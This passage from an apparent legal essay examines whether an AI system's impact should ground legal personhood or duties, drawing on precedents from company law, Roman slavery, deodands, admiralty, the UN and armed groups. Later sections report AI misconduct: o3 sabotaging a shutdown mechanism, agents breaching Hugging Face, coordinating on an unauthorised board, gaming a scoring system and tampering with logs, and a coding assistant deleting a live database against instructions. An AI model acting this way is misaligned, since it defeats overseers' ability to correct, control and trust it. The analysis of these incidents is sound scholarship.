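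Ohio's bill would deny AI systems legal status whatever their impact, but it uses impact to determine when their owners have duties. Owners would have to supervise any system that "could reasonably be expected to impact human welfare, property, or public safety", and their safety measures would have to match the potential harm. Missouri's bill contains nearly the same rule. A legislator can therefore consider impact legally important without thinking it justifies granting an AI system legal personhood.

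### Premature laws and evaded responsibility

Critics think these laws settle the question too early. AI Frontiers accepts that today's language models probably should not be legal persons. But it argues that nobody yet knows whether some form of legal status would make advanced agents safer, and that a general ban could prevent legislators from finding out. It favors narrower prohibitions, for example on AI systems voting or marrying.

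The Regulatory Review adds that none of the laws or bills it examined has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. It suggests that a ban could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or that a report by a body such as the US National Academies could trigger a review if the science changed.

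A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, so the critics' point is about who has to act. An expiry clause would require the ban's supporters to win another vote to keep it, instead of requiring its opponents to win one to repeal it. That matters if the opponents are speaking for systems that cannot vote or lobby.

The criticism is more persuasive against the declarations of nonsentience in Ohio and Missouri than against a simple refusal of personhood. A legislature can decide who may own property, but declaring a system nonsentient does not make it so. If the declaration were wrong, a court would still have to follow it. Ehrett dislikes this wording for the opposite reason. He thinks the denial implies that AI is more than a tool, since nobody passes a law stating that hammers are not persons.

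Sponsors answer that companies will blame their software if the law lets them. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop them shifting "accidents onto the AI", and Missouri's bill would void any attempt to blame an AI system alone. The danger is real, but a liability rule can prevent it without a ban on personhood, as California's statute on autonomous AI shows. Neither Idaho's law nor Tennessee's definition includes a rule on who pays for harm. A ban with an expiry date would also protect victims while it lasted, although companies might lobby against its renewal.

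### A powerful system that feels nothing

Suppose an AI system allocates scarce medicines among a country's hospitals. Its decisions affect millions of patients, and everyone somehow knows it has no experiences.

Ehrett would treat the system as a tool and hold its developer or operator responsible. Utah would refuse it personhood even if personhood would help patients. Sebo would give it no protection for its own sake unless the ability to pursue goals matters morally even without feeling, and he thinks there is at least a small chance that it does. But he acknowledges that there may be instrumental reasons for legal status. Alexander and Simon also allow that an AI-run company could have ordinary corporate personhood.

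Companies are a difficult case for anyone who thinks that only an entity's nature can justify any legal status, because a company feels nothing and is still a legal person. Ehrett and the sponsors of the exclusion laws can reply that human beings form companies and answer for them. But that reply is about accountability, and if accountability is what matters, a legislature could require it directly.

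The case gives little support to the impact criterion either. The system's impact is a good reason to regulate it closely, but if a health ministry runs it, patients can sue the ministry. As with a large payment system, the argument for legal status is much stronger if nobody is responsible for the system.

### A sentient system that affects nobody

Suppose a system that can suffer is running on a disconnected computer in a storeroom. It produces no output, nobody communicates with it, and its owner has forgotten that it exists. Nothing would be different for anyone else if the system did not exist.

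For Sebo, the system has a claim to protection because it can suffer. Alexander and Simon would ask whether it met their other criteria, but could support a welfare law even if it did not. Under the Ohio bill, the system would be legally nonsentient even though it suffers. Under Ehrett's theory, it would also have no rights, but someone who shared his view of human nature could still condemn cruelty to it, as many people condemn cruelty to animals.

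An impact criterion gives the forgotten system no status. If the system's own suffering counted as an impact, every sentient being would qualify because it was sentient, regardless of how much it affected the world. The system also fails Wojtczak's test of social participation because it has no relationships, whereas the brother in a coma she describes is still somebody's husband.

The law could enforce a right that nobody will ever claim, though a defender could also say that the right would be useless. A legislature could forbid owners to leave such systems running, and inspectors could enforce the rule. Killing a hermit whom nobody knows would also be murder, even if his death made no difference to anyone else.

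Another reply is that a law like Kurki's imagined Robot Welfare Act could protect the system, so impact could remain the criterion for personhood. This works for a system with the mental life of an ant or a dog, but much less well for one with the mental life of the hermit, who is entitled to more than freedom from cruelty.

A defender of the impact criterion can answer both cases by limiting it to duties and powers. Protection from suffering would then depend on what the system is, while a duty of care or the power to make contracts could depend partly on what it does. Kurki's division between passive and active incidents makes this possible. The law could protect the system in the storeroom without giving it duties, and give duties to the one that allocates medicines without protecting it. But the defender would have to give up the claim that impact is a general ground for legal status,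 and would still have to explain why the medicines system, and not the ministry that runs it, should have the duty.

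## How existing law treats powerful actors that are not human beings

A legislature deciding whether to give duties or powers to an AI system, such as one that allocates medicines, could consult precedents. Courts and lawmakers have long dealt with companies, ships, international organisations and other influential things that are not individual human beings. They recognised some as legal persons and treated others as property, and their reasons show how much weight they gave to impact.

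### Companies and registration

A company becomes a legal person when an official registers it, whatever its expected impact. In the English case *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), a London bootmaker had turned his business into a company whose shareholders were himself, his wife and five of their children. When the company failed, its liquidator argued that it was only Salomon under another name. The House of Lords disagreed, holding that the company was a separate person because Salomon had followed the registration rules, no matter how small it was or how completely he controlled it.

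A business does not become a legal person by being large. An ordinary partnership is a legal person in Scotland but not in England, so two firms with the same staff, clients and income can differ in status because of the law that governs them. Size does affect a company's duties, since large companies must follow some rules that small ones are exempt from, but those rules apply to companies that are already legal persons.

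Corporations in the United States also hold some constitutional rights, a doctrine that Kurki calls idiosyncratic. These rights do not depend on impact either. A corporation with two employees can claim freedom of speech without showing that it influences public debate.

Company law therefore does not support the impact criterion, but it shows that lawmakers can create a legal person without asking about its impact or inner nature.

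### What American courts look for

Registration usually settles whether a body is a legal person, but courts sometimes have to decide the question for less familiar bodies. *Artificially Intelligent Persons* (Banteka, 2021) examines how American courts have done this since 1809. Banteka searched for decisions containing terms such as "legal person", "artificial entities" and "juridical person", left out disputes about fetuses, and continued until her searches produced nothing new. Her final sample had 53 cases from federal and state courts.

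She then read the passages in which the judges explained why something was or was not a legal person, and labeled each reason. After several rounds of merging overlapping labels, she had a list of 32 conditions. A single decision could mention several of them.

| Condition | Share of the 53 cases |
|---|---|
| A statute makes the entity a person | 47% |
| The entity can sue and be sued | 40% |
| A statute covers the entity by implication | 15% |
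| The entity is similar to a natural person | 6% |
| Autonomy | 2% |

Novelli and colleagues give 15% for the right to sue, but in these counts 15% is the share of statutes that cover an entity by implication.

The order differs by level of court. Lower state courts relied on a statute in 67% of their cases, and federal district courts in 36%. These differences may mean little, because each level accounts for only 8 to 14 cases and a single decision changes its percentages by 7 to 13 points.

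None of the 32 conditions is about how much an entity affects other people. The closest is whether the entity has responsibilities towards society. The list includes size only as something irrelevant to personhood.

Some individual cases illustrate the same point. In 1809, the Supreme Court had to decide whether the Bank of the United States, then the country's most important financial institution, could sue in federal court. The answer depended on which states its members were citizens of. Few bodies have more influence over a city than its council, but in 1994 a Louisiana appeals court held that the city council of Lafayette was not a "juridical person" with the right to sue and be sued.

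Banteka concludes that the case law prevents courts from making AI systems legal persons and should make legislators hesitate. The claim about courts goes further than her evidence. Most of the disputes were about corporations, partnerships and public bodies, and a judge deciding whether the word "person" in a tax statute includes a railway has no reason to discuss the railway's effect on society. The counts show that courts have not relied on impact, but they don't show that courts would reject an argument based on it.

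She also stresses that courts often describe an artificial person as a group of individuals, which an AI system is not. This condition appears in three of the lower state court decisions, a quarter of the total. In two of those three, the court was explaining why corporations can be persons when chimpanzees cannot.

Impact matters more in her explanation of why courts reason in a circle, treating results of personhood, such as the ability to sue, as signs of it. In her account, corporations were already doing business, with legal effects, when courts had few coherent statutes to apply to them. Judges looked for things corporations could already do in practice and made those abilities official. If she is right, the growing importance of corporations forced courts to consider their status, which is the weak reading of the argument from impact. However, her counts do not test this history, and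 the history does not imply that the most influential corporations had the best claim to personhood.

### Slaves in Roman business

Roman slaves were human beings, but Roman law classed them as property. They are a common precedent in writing about AI because many ran businesses, and the law had to decide who was liable for their contracts.

The owner was usually liable to a slave's creditors, up to the value of the *peculium*, the fund that Leibo and colleagues want to imitate. The owner could first deduct whatever the slave owed to the household. If a slave had a fund of 10,000 sesterces and owed the owner 3,000, the other creditors could recover no more than 7,000 between them.

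Other rules increased the owner's liability. An owner who had benefited from a deal, for example when the slave borrowed money to repair the owner's roof, also had to pay back the value of that benefit. An owner who had ordered the contract, or had put the slave in charge of a shop, was liable in full. Liability thus depended on the owner's involvement rather than the size of the slave's business.

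Great influence did not change a Roman slave's legal status. An inscription from Rome commemorates Musicus Scurranus, a slave of the emperor Tiberius who handled treasury money in Gaul and had more than a dozen slaves of his own. He was still a slave when he died, although he had controlled more money than most free citizens.

Commercial success could lead to freedom indirectly, since some slaves bought their freedom with money from the *peculium*. But this required the owner's agreement, and a successful slave was more valuable to keep.

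The Roman rules offer a useful way to divide losses between an owner and outsiders, but they are a bad guide to who deserves legal status. Slavery was wrong because slaves were people, and a slave who carried water had as strong a claim to freedom as one who managed a treasury. The rules may also work less well for AI systems, because a slave who hoped to buy freedom had a reason to protect the fund, and an AI system may have no such hope.

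### Objects that caused a death

Until 1846, an inquest jury in England could declare that an animal or a movable object had caused a person's death. The animal or object then became a "deodand", or gift to God, and its owner had to give up either it or its value to the Crown, or to a local landowner or institution that held the Crown's right. A speaker in the House of Lords explained in 1845 that this forfeiture was not a punishment for any offence by the owner, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates.

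This rule attached a legal consequence to an effect on the world, but the consequence was forfeiture. The scale of the effect also mattered less than which object the jury picked. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes the case of Elyas Ide, a sailor who fell from a mast. The jury blamed his drunkenness and a moving rope, so it valued only the rope, at 10 shillings, and not the ship.

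Juries had great freedom in choosing which object to declare a deodand. In 1272, William le Cupere climbed into a church belfry to look for pigeons, fell through an opening and died the next day. The jury declared the ladder a deodand, although he was no longer on it when he fell.

Railway accidents led juries to set much larger deodands. On Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western train hit a landslide at Sonning. The company had placed the third-class coaches close to the engine, and the heavy goods behind crushed them. Nine people died. The jury set a deodand of £1,000 and attached "great blame" to the company. *The Times* reported that friends of the dead would receive £100 each. The company's accounts show no sign that it paid the £1,000 to the lord of the manor, who might have been entitled to it.

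Judges disliked deodands. In 1842, Lord Denman struck down one of £800. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and member of Parliament, presided over an inquest that imposed a deodand of £2,000 on a railway company for keeping an employee who had already committed serious offences. Wakley checked the paperwork with the Attorney General, but the Court of Queen's Bench still struck down the award.

Parliament abolished deodands from 1 September 1846. It described the old law as "unreasonable and inconvenient" in the preamble to the abolition Act, which Western Australian Legislation reproduces in *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)*. In the same year, it allowed relatives of someone killed by another's fault to claim damages. They previously could not, because a negligence claim ended with the victim's death.

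When machines became much more dangerous, Parliament abolished the deodand, which depended on identifying the object that had caused a death, and gave families a claim against whoever was at fault. Gervais and Nay recommend this approach for AI. Kirton-Darling is less sure that the change was progress, because the deodand had given local people a way to respond to dangers around them, and he thinks the new claim was arbitrary in its own way.

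A modern deodand would allow a court to confiscate an AI system that had killed someone. The court would first have to decide whether to confiscate only the running copy involved in the death or the model behind it. The copy might be worth almost nothing, while the model might be worth billions.

### Ships as defendants

Admiralty law, which governs ships and shipping, goes a little further and makes the object a defendant. In *The Malek Adhel* (1844), the United States Supreme Court allowed the government to confiscate an armed American merchant ship under a statute against piracy because its captain had stopped and fired on other vessels. The owners lost the ship even though they had neither known about nor approved his actions, but the Court returned the cargo to them.

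Justice Joseph Story wrote that admiralty courts treat the ship itself as the offender, whatever its owner did or knew. His reason was practical. Seizing the ship was often "the only adequate means of suppressing the offence or wrong", and he did not think that ships had guilty minds.

Leibo and colleagues give the same reason for letting courts proceed against AI agents. This reason depends on whether a court can reach anyone else, so a fishing boat can be a defendant as easily as an ocean liner. The ship also gains nothing from being a defendant, since it cannot own property or object to being sold, and its owners appear in court to defend it.

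Courts have since disagreed about whether the ship is really the defendant. American law still largely treats it that way, but in 1997 the House of Lords decided in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* that a claim against a ship is in substance a claim against its owners. English courts can still arrest ships, so arrest evidently does not require anyone to believe that the ship did wrong.

Seizing an AI agent's assets in the same way would leave open whether the agent should have any rights or duties of its own.

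### The United Nations

International law offers a better candidate for a precedent in which influence led to personhood. In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to one of its staff. International claims had traditionally been between states, and the Charter, the UN's founding treaty, did not settle the question. The Court answered in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949).

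The Court's argument that the UN is an international person has five steps:

1. The subjects of a legal system do not all have to be alike, and their nature "depends upon the needs of the community".
2. The member states had given the UN its own organs and important political tasks. They had promised to assist it and to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and had made treaties with it.
3. The UN was already exercising functions and rights that only international personality could explain, and without personality it could not do what its founders intended.
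4. By entrusting these functions to the UN, the members had also given it the competence to perform them effectively.
5. The UN is therefore an international person, although it is not a state and does not have all the rights of one.

The International Court of Justice then decided that the extent of the UN's rights depended on its purposes and functions. The UN could not do its work if fifty-eight or more foreign ministries had to act together every time it had a complaint, so its members must have given it the capacity to bring claims itself. UN staff on dangerous missions also needed to be able to rely on the organisation rather than on their own governments, which might be weak or hostile to the mission. All fifteen judges agreed that the UN could claim for damage to itself, and eleven agreed that it could also claim for the harm to the victim.

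A supporter of the impact criterion can cite much of the Court's reasoning. The Court appealed to the needs of the community, treated the UN's actual activities as evidence of its status, and mentioned the importance and wide scope of the UN's tasks.

But the Court's reasoning would apply equally to a small organisation with one modest task, provided that its members had assigned the task and the organisation needed legal personality to perform it. The Court based part of its argument on a 1926 opinion about the International Labour Organization, whose responsibilities are much narrower. Conversely, the G7 group of wealthy democracies has more influence than most international organisations, yet it is not a legal person, because its members never gave it a charter or functions separate from their own.

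The International Court of Justice did consider scale at one point in the opinion, but only the number of states that had founded the UN, not how much the UN had achieved. A state outside the UN might have objected that it had never agreed to the UN's legal personality. The Court replied that fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", could create a legal person that non-members had to recognise as well.

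An entity passes the resulting test if it needs legal status to perform a task that others have given it. A large impact is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass. The system that allocates medicines would fail, because the health ministry can sign the contracts and appear in court.

A harder case would be a system that balanced electricity supplies across thirty countries that had all agreed to follow its instructions. Getting thirty energy ministries to approve every transaction would be as impractical as consulting fifty-eight foreign ministries, so somebody would need the power to act for all of them. The countries could give that power to a new organisation that ran the system, much as the UN's members founded the UN in 1945. The system itself would need legal status only if the organisation could not act for it effectively, perhaps because the people in charge could not keep up with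 its decisions. Even then, the countries might prefer to authorise the system in advance to act in the organisation's name, as a bank does with its trading software.

### Armed groups that control territory

The UN received its powers from states. A rebel army takes its power by force, and international law treats it very differently.

Article 3 of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, called Common Article 3 because it appears in all of them, applies to armed conflicts inside a single country. It binds rebels as well as governments. Each side must treat humanely anyone who is not fighting, including prisoners and the wounded, and must not murder them, torture them or take hostages. Governments feared that accepting such rules would give rebels some official standing, so the article ends by stating that its application does not affect the legal status of the parties.

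Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty, adds more detailed duties, for example on fair trials and the protection of medical staff. It applies when a country that has joined it is fighting an organised group under responsible command. The group must control enough territory to carry out sustained military operations and implement the Protocol.

Among these precedents, this one most clearly links an actor's power to its duties. But the Protocol's test is control, not the amount of harm a group causes. A group that killed hundreds of people with bombs in the capital but held no land would not meet it, while a group that caused fewer deaths but held a province and fought the army from there probably would.

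A group that controls territory can run a prison or a field hospital. It makes sense to require that the prison be humane and the hospital safe, because the group's control shows that it is able to comply.

An older practice did give rebels a limited status. In 1861, early in the American Civil War, Britain declared itself neutral and so recognised the Confederacy as a belligerent, though not as a state. This gave the Confederacy some of the rights of a party to a war, such as the right to stop and search neutral ships. Britain could do this without approving of the rebellion. A war on that scale affected British trade, and British captains needed to know which rules applied when a Confederate warship stopped them.

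Recognition of belligerency is probably the closest any legal practice has come to granting status because of impact. But it is a weak basis for a general rule, because foreign governments decided for themselves when to grant it, usually with their own interests in mind, and the practice fell out of use during the twentieth century.

The comparison with AI is reasonable when the aim is control. A legislature could require any system able to shut down a port to meet certain standards, without thinking that the system deserved anything in return. The comparison fails when it comes to obedience, because an armed group consists of people who can read the Protocol, and a court can try its commanders for war crimes. Duties for an AI system would be effective only if its developers had built it to follow them, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues emphasize design so strongly.

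### The Whanganui River

New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. The statute recognises the river as Te Awa Tupua, a living whole that runs from the mountains to the sea and includes its physical and spiritual elements. Two guardians, one chosen by the Māori peoples of the river and one by the government, speak and act on its behalf.

The statute that made the Whanganui River a legal person settled a dispute that had lasted for more than a century. Māori had objected to the Crown's control of the river and to damage from gravel extraction, among other things. A hydroelectric scheme also diverts water from its upper reaches. The river became a person because it mattered greatly to people whose rights the Crown had ignored, and because others had harmed it. Parliament was not responding to the power of the river, which has flooded the city at its mouth many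 times.

A river's impact on people can count against recognising it as a legal person. In March 2017, a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. The state government appealed, partly because it was unclear who would have to compensate the victims if one of the rivers flooded. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July.

Status based on value and vulnerability could in principle extend to an AI system. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a family that consults a system trained on a dead grandmother's diaries. Such a family might ask for a guardian to protect the system. The reason for the guardian would be the family's attachment, just as the Māori relationship with the river was the reason for protecting it. A trading system that moved markets every day would have no claim on this basis if nobody cared whether it survived.

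### What impact brought in each case

| Precedent | Legal status | Duties, liability or protection | Did impact bring it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal person on registration | Full liability for its own debts; property and contract rights | No, though size can add duties |
| Roman slave in business | Property | The owner was liable, often only up to the value of the fund | No |
| Deodand | Property | The owner lost the object or its value | Partly: a death led to forfeiture |
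| Ship | Defendant, at least in form | A court can seize and sell it | Partly: a wrong or unpaid claim leads to seizure |
| United Nations | International person | Rights and duties that match its functions | Partly: its functions mattered, not their size |
| Armed group | Unchanged | Humanitarian duties | Yes, for the further duties under Additional Protocol II |
| Whanganui River | Legal person | Guardians protect its health and interests | No |

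No precedent in the table supports the strong version of the argument from impact, which holds that a large enough effect is sufficient for legal recognition. The rules on armed groups in international law support a narrower version, in which the power to affect people brings duties.

The legal difference between the UN and an armed group matters for AI because it depends on how each obtained its power. States deliberately gave the UN its functions, and its legal personality followed from those functions. Rebels who took control of a province without permission acquired duties, but the states that drafted Common Article 3 made sure that these duties gave the rebels no legal status. The recognition of the Confederacy is a limited exception.

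This distinction is worth keeping because if ambitious groups could gain legal status by seizing power, they would have one more reason to seize it. Companies would likewise have a reason to release AI agents into markets without permission and later argue that the agents had become too important to ignore.

An AI system that a government had formally given a public task would resemble the UN, although the government could usually answer for it. An ownerless agent that had become important without anyone's approval would be more like an armed group. By that analogy, it should have duties before it has any rights, and the first difficulty would be that it has no commander to put on trial.

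## Whose impact is being counted

Measuring an AI system's impact requires first deciding what belongs to the system. A court can often find out which soldiers and officers of a rebel army took part in an attack, but an AI system may run as thousands of copies, some lasting only a few minutes, and it may work with systems from other companies.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent speed up his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a model from another company and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents, while his voice assistant coordinates with them. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running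 the agent that approved the connection. He cannot say how many AI systems were involved or which ones broke the law.

### Five possible units

A regulator could count the impact of the model weights, a single running copy, a group of cooperating copies, a deployed service or the company that operates it. The choice affects what the law can do afterwards, because a duty has little effect unless a court can find the entity that holds it, take something from that entity and expect it to still exist when the case ends.

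| Unit | Finding a defendant | Holding assets | Lasting over time | Imposing a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Easy to name, but many users may run the same file | Only if a statute allowed it | Until someone retrains or deletes them | Withdrawal affects every user, including innocent ones |
| Running copy | Hard without reliable logs | Impractical for short-lived copies | Minutes to years | Easy to stop, but another copy can take over |
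| Group of copies | Hard, because membership changes | Only with a shared account | Often no longer than the task | Must reach most of the group |
| Deployed service | Easy, since it has a name and a provider | Through its operator | Yes, even if the model changes | An authority can suspend it |
| Operating company | Easy, from the company register | Yes | Yes | Fines, damages or dissolution |

People usually use "the model" to mean the weights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* points out that a system such as ChatGPT is an abstract mathematical model, and that a different server may run it each time someone uses it. If the model were a legal person, a court would have to decide whether it was still the same person after retraining. The court would also need a rule for merged models. When two companies merge, at least one normally ceases to exist and the survivor takes over its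 debts. But a developer can merge two models and keep running both originals, so three systems might have a claim to the same contract.

Treating each running copy as a person avoids some of these problems but creates too many persons, because anyone able to pay for more servers could create more rights holders. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* gives the example of a company that creates hundreds of AI "persons", each of which acquires copyrights far faster than a human author could.

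Leibo and colleagues choose a narrower unit, the long-running agent that remembers past interactions and adapts to them. This unit suits a companion or a business agent that deals with the same people for years. It works less well if someone copies the agent along with its memory, because both copies then remember making the same promises.

A deployed service is easier to track. A bank's customer assistant can keep its name, customers and complaint records while the bank replaces the model behind it. But then the service's record may be weak evidence about the current model. The service also includes prices, menus and perhaps human staff, so some of its impact doesn't come from AI.

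The operating company meets every practical requirement in the table, but choosing it means measuring the company's impact instead of the AI system's. A bank's impact, for example, includes the effects of its branches and lending policy, and the bank is already a legal person.

### How the unit changes the total

Suppose an insurer uses a licensed model to assess 10,000 claims a year. It starts a new copy for each claim, and each copy awards €50 less than a human assessor would have. One copy's impact is €50, and the service's is €500,000 a year. If twenty such insurers use the same model, the impact of the weights is €10 million a year.

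A law that recognised any system with an annual impact above €1 million would therefore cover the weights but not the service. If the threshold were €100,000, the service would qualify too, but the insurer could divide it into ten services with an impact of €50,000 each, even though claimants would lose as much as before. A company that wanted recognition for its systems could instead combine several products under one name.

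Adding up the copies does not solve this. If one copy had failed to start, the insurer would have started another, and the claimant would have received the same reduced payment. Compared with that baseline, no single copy made a difference, although together the copies cost claimants €500,000. Wojtczak's test of absence has the same weakness when a shop can quickly replace its customer service bot.

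The unit should therefore depend on the purpose of the measurement. A safety regulator worried about a fault common to all twenty insurers should look at the weights. A claimant who wants to know why she received too little needs the record of one copy, and a court deciding whether the insurer acted carelessly would examine the service.

### Thin and thick identity

One of the two tasks Arbel and colleagues distinguish in identifying AI agents is "thin" identification, which links each action to a human principal, much as banks must check who their customers are. It does not require a theory of what an AI agent is, as long as the action can be traced to a person. But people who risk liability have a reason to hide their connection to an agent, and starting a new copy of a model is far easier than stealing a human identity.

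"Thick" identification divides AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals. Arbel and colleagues want this because they think the law will sometimes have to influence an agent directly, in cases where no human could reasonably have predicted or prevented its actions.

They explain the requirement with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. But suppose each twin is satisfied as long as either gets what she wants. Anna might then confess to everything so that Betty can carry on, or give Betty her money before a court can take it. The law should treat the twins as separate in the first situation and as one agent in the second. The correct unit depends on whose success the wrongdoer cares about, which can't be determined from a shared face or, for AI systems,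 shared weights.

Some evidence suggests this matters for present AI systems. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. In initial trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. It resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models act as if the survival of other copies matters to them. If so, stopping one copy would be a weak sanction. But small changes of wording can alter a model's behaviour for many reasons, and replacing "yourself" with "the machine" reduced resistance only in o3.

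Even with better experiments, investigators would have trouble finding an agent's boundaries. Two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one, and researchers cannot yet read a model's goals reliably from its weights. A group may also include models from several developers. Thick identity is therefore a poor starting point for measuring impact, because a regulator would have to settle a hard question about goals before counting anything.

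### Letting a company define the unit

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the problem with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Each of its official acts would need a digital certificate, which the owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could then pass limited powers to other AI systems.

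They expect a coherent agent to develop within this structure. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so a manager would have a strong reason to keep the certificate away from systems with different goals. An A-corp that shared it carelessly would lose its resources and eventually fail. Each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent and respond to the threat of damages, even if its members ran on different models.

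This is a prediction about a kind of company that does not yet exist. Badly run human companies can survive for decades, especially if they face little competition, and an A-corp could do serious damage before it ran out of money. The certificate also leaves a gap, because an act without one would not legally be the A-corp's act. A system could therefore keep its A-corp from being held liable for harm by leaving the certificate out. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and suggest that governments could require A-corps for access to computing power, for example.

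*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* agrees that a corporate form makes the identity of the AI system less important, because lawmakers can state which software, hardware and outputs the company is responsible for. But the software would still be an object, with no legal right to control the company that acts for it. The paper also notes that AI developers can already create subsidiaries, and doubts that another company would solve the problem of responsibility.

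An A-corp would be convenient to measure because it would have accounts and a list of contracts. But its size would depend on its owner, who could put a hundred agents into one A-corp or divide them among twenty. Its recorded impact would be that of the whole company and would not show which AI systems had produced it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part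 in the attack.

How large the incident looks depends on what is counted. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 hostile actions from its logs, while METR counted 700 attackers. The agents might also be counted as one group, since they shared information and worked towards a common end. Only one company operated them.

The group is the most natural unit for explaining how the breach happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents in separate test environments that found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying together to make the scoring system accept the results. An investigator who examined one agent at a time would probably miss how they divided the work. Removing any one of the 700 agents might have changed nothing, but that would be a poor reason to conclude that none of them had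 an impact.

Yet it is unclear which agents belong to the group. About 500 agents were on the board but did not join the attack, and at least one stayed out because it judged the activity malicious. Some of the others might have helped only with the cheating. A court that treated everyone on the board as one agent would hold the agent that refused responsible for the attack. Treating the model's weights as the responsible unit would have a similar effect, since a sanction on a model affects every copy, whatever that copy did.

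The records are also imperfect. METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs. Investigators working inside OpenAI for six days could not assume the transcripts were authentic, so an outside regulator would find it even harder to count participants.

Hugging Face could identify a defendant without knowing how many agents were involved. OpenAI had developed the agents and was running them, so thin identification leads to the company. The number of agents still matters for understanding the breach and preventing another.

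### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The same problem can arise in a routine safety test. Suppose a tester tests several models in 122 runs in total and records 19 actions that the models took without permission. These actions occur in 10 of the runs, and one model took 17 of the 19 actions.

| What is counted | Result | Impression it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 19 | Repeated misconduct |
| Runs | 10 of 122, or about 8% | Misconduct is uncommon |
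| Actions by model | 17 of 19, or about 89%, by one model | A problem with one product |

All three results are correct, but they support different decisions. An operator can use the share of runs to estimate how often to expect trouble. A buyer choosing between models needs the results for each one. The number of actions is a better measure of how far a system goes once a run turns bad, because one bad run can contain several actions.

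If each run uses a single model, the other models' two actions came from one or two of the ten runs, so the model with 17 actions accounts for the other eight or nine. Its rate of misconduct also depends on how many runs it had in total. Eight runs with misconduct would be 40% of 20 runs but 10% of 80. The total of 17 actions is therefore not enough to compare it with other models.

A legal threshold would have to specify one of these measures in advance. This model would meet a threshold of more than ten unsanctioned actions. If the threshold were unsanctioned actions in more than 10% of runs, the tested systems as a whole would not meet it, though this model might.

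### The system's contribution and everyone else's

Whichever unit a regulator chooses, people contribute to its effects. A developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a service and a user gives it a task. The person affected often has to act as well, for example by following advice or signing a contract.

Arbel and colleagues trace an agent's goals to six sources: its training data, the training meant to give it values, the training that rewards correct answers, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the environment. People supply or arrange most of these. Arbel and colleagues still describe the goals as the agent's own, because no human knows or shares the exact combination that results.

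That description is reasonable if goals shaped by outside influences can still count as an agent's "own", as human goals shaped by upbringing and circumstances do. But it does not reduce the developer's contribution. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to ask which "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment conditions produced them. If OpenAI's training had rewarded high scores regardless of how the agents obtained them, the company would have helped to create the motive for the breach, even though nobody there chose Hugging Face as a target.

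Contributions of this kind do not have to add up to 100%. There would have been no breach if the agents' isolation had worked or if the agents had not attacked, so each cause was necessary for the whole effect. Formulas can divide the credit between such causes, but the result depends on which causes the investigator includes. Leaving out the failed isolation, for example, would overstate the agents' importance.

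### Effects that the operator intended

An AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing, according to a report that Arbel and colleagues cite. If the owner had instead ordered the deletion to destroy evidence, the same data would have been lost, but the decision would have been the owner's. And if the owner would otherwise have deleted the database by hand, the assistant would have made no difference to the outcome.

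The two versions show why comparison with a baseline is not enough. A regulator also has to ask whether the system selected the effect or only carried it out. A system can have a very large impact even when it only does what its operator intended. For example, a fraudster who could write 20 messages a day might send 100,000 with a language model, and nearly all the additional messages would depend on the model.

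Whether such an effect should count as the system's own depends on the legal consequence being considered. It should count towards imposing a duty to refuse, because O'Keefe and colleagues worry about exactly this kind of obedience. It should not count towards letting the system own property or make contracts, since the fraud is evidence of what the fraudster wanted.

When a user gives an AI system a broad instruction, both of them shape the result. If a landlord tells software to raise every rent by 5%, the increase is the landlord's decision. If the landlord asks it to maximise income and it raises rents by 12%, the landlord intended an increase, but the software chose the amount. The developer influenced that choice through training. A tenant who signs at the new rent also contributes to the result, although perhaps only because moving would cost more.

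One way to identify the system's own contribution is to ask which of its choices the operator would have stopped if it had seen them in advance. The database deletion clearly passes this test, and the breach of Hugging Face very probably does. Most of the trades made by the bank's software in Kurki's example do not, because the bank wants them and would approve them if it had time. The 12% rent increase is harder to classify, since the landlord may welcome the money and later claim to have known nothing about it.

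The test would also need evidence from before the event, such as written limits on what the system may do. Otherwise, operators could disown whatever went badly. But operators also have some control over the written limits, and a company could make its system appear more independent by giving it vaguer instructions.

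## Legal tests that already measure influence

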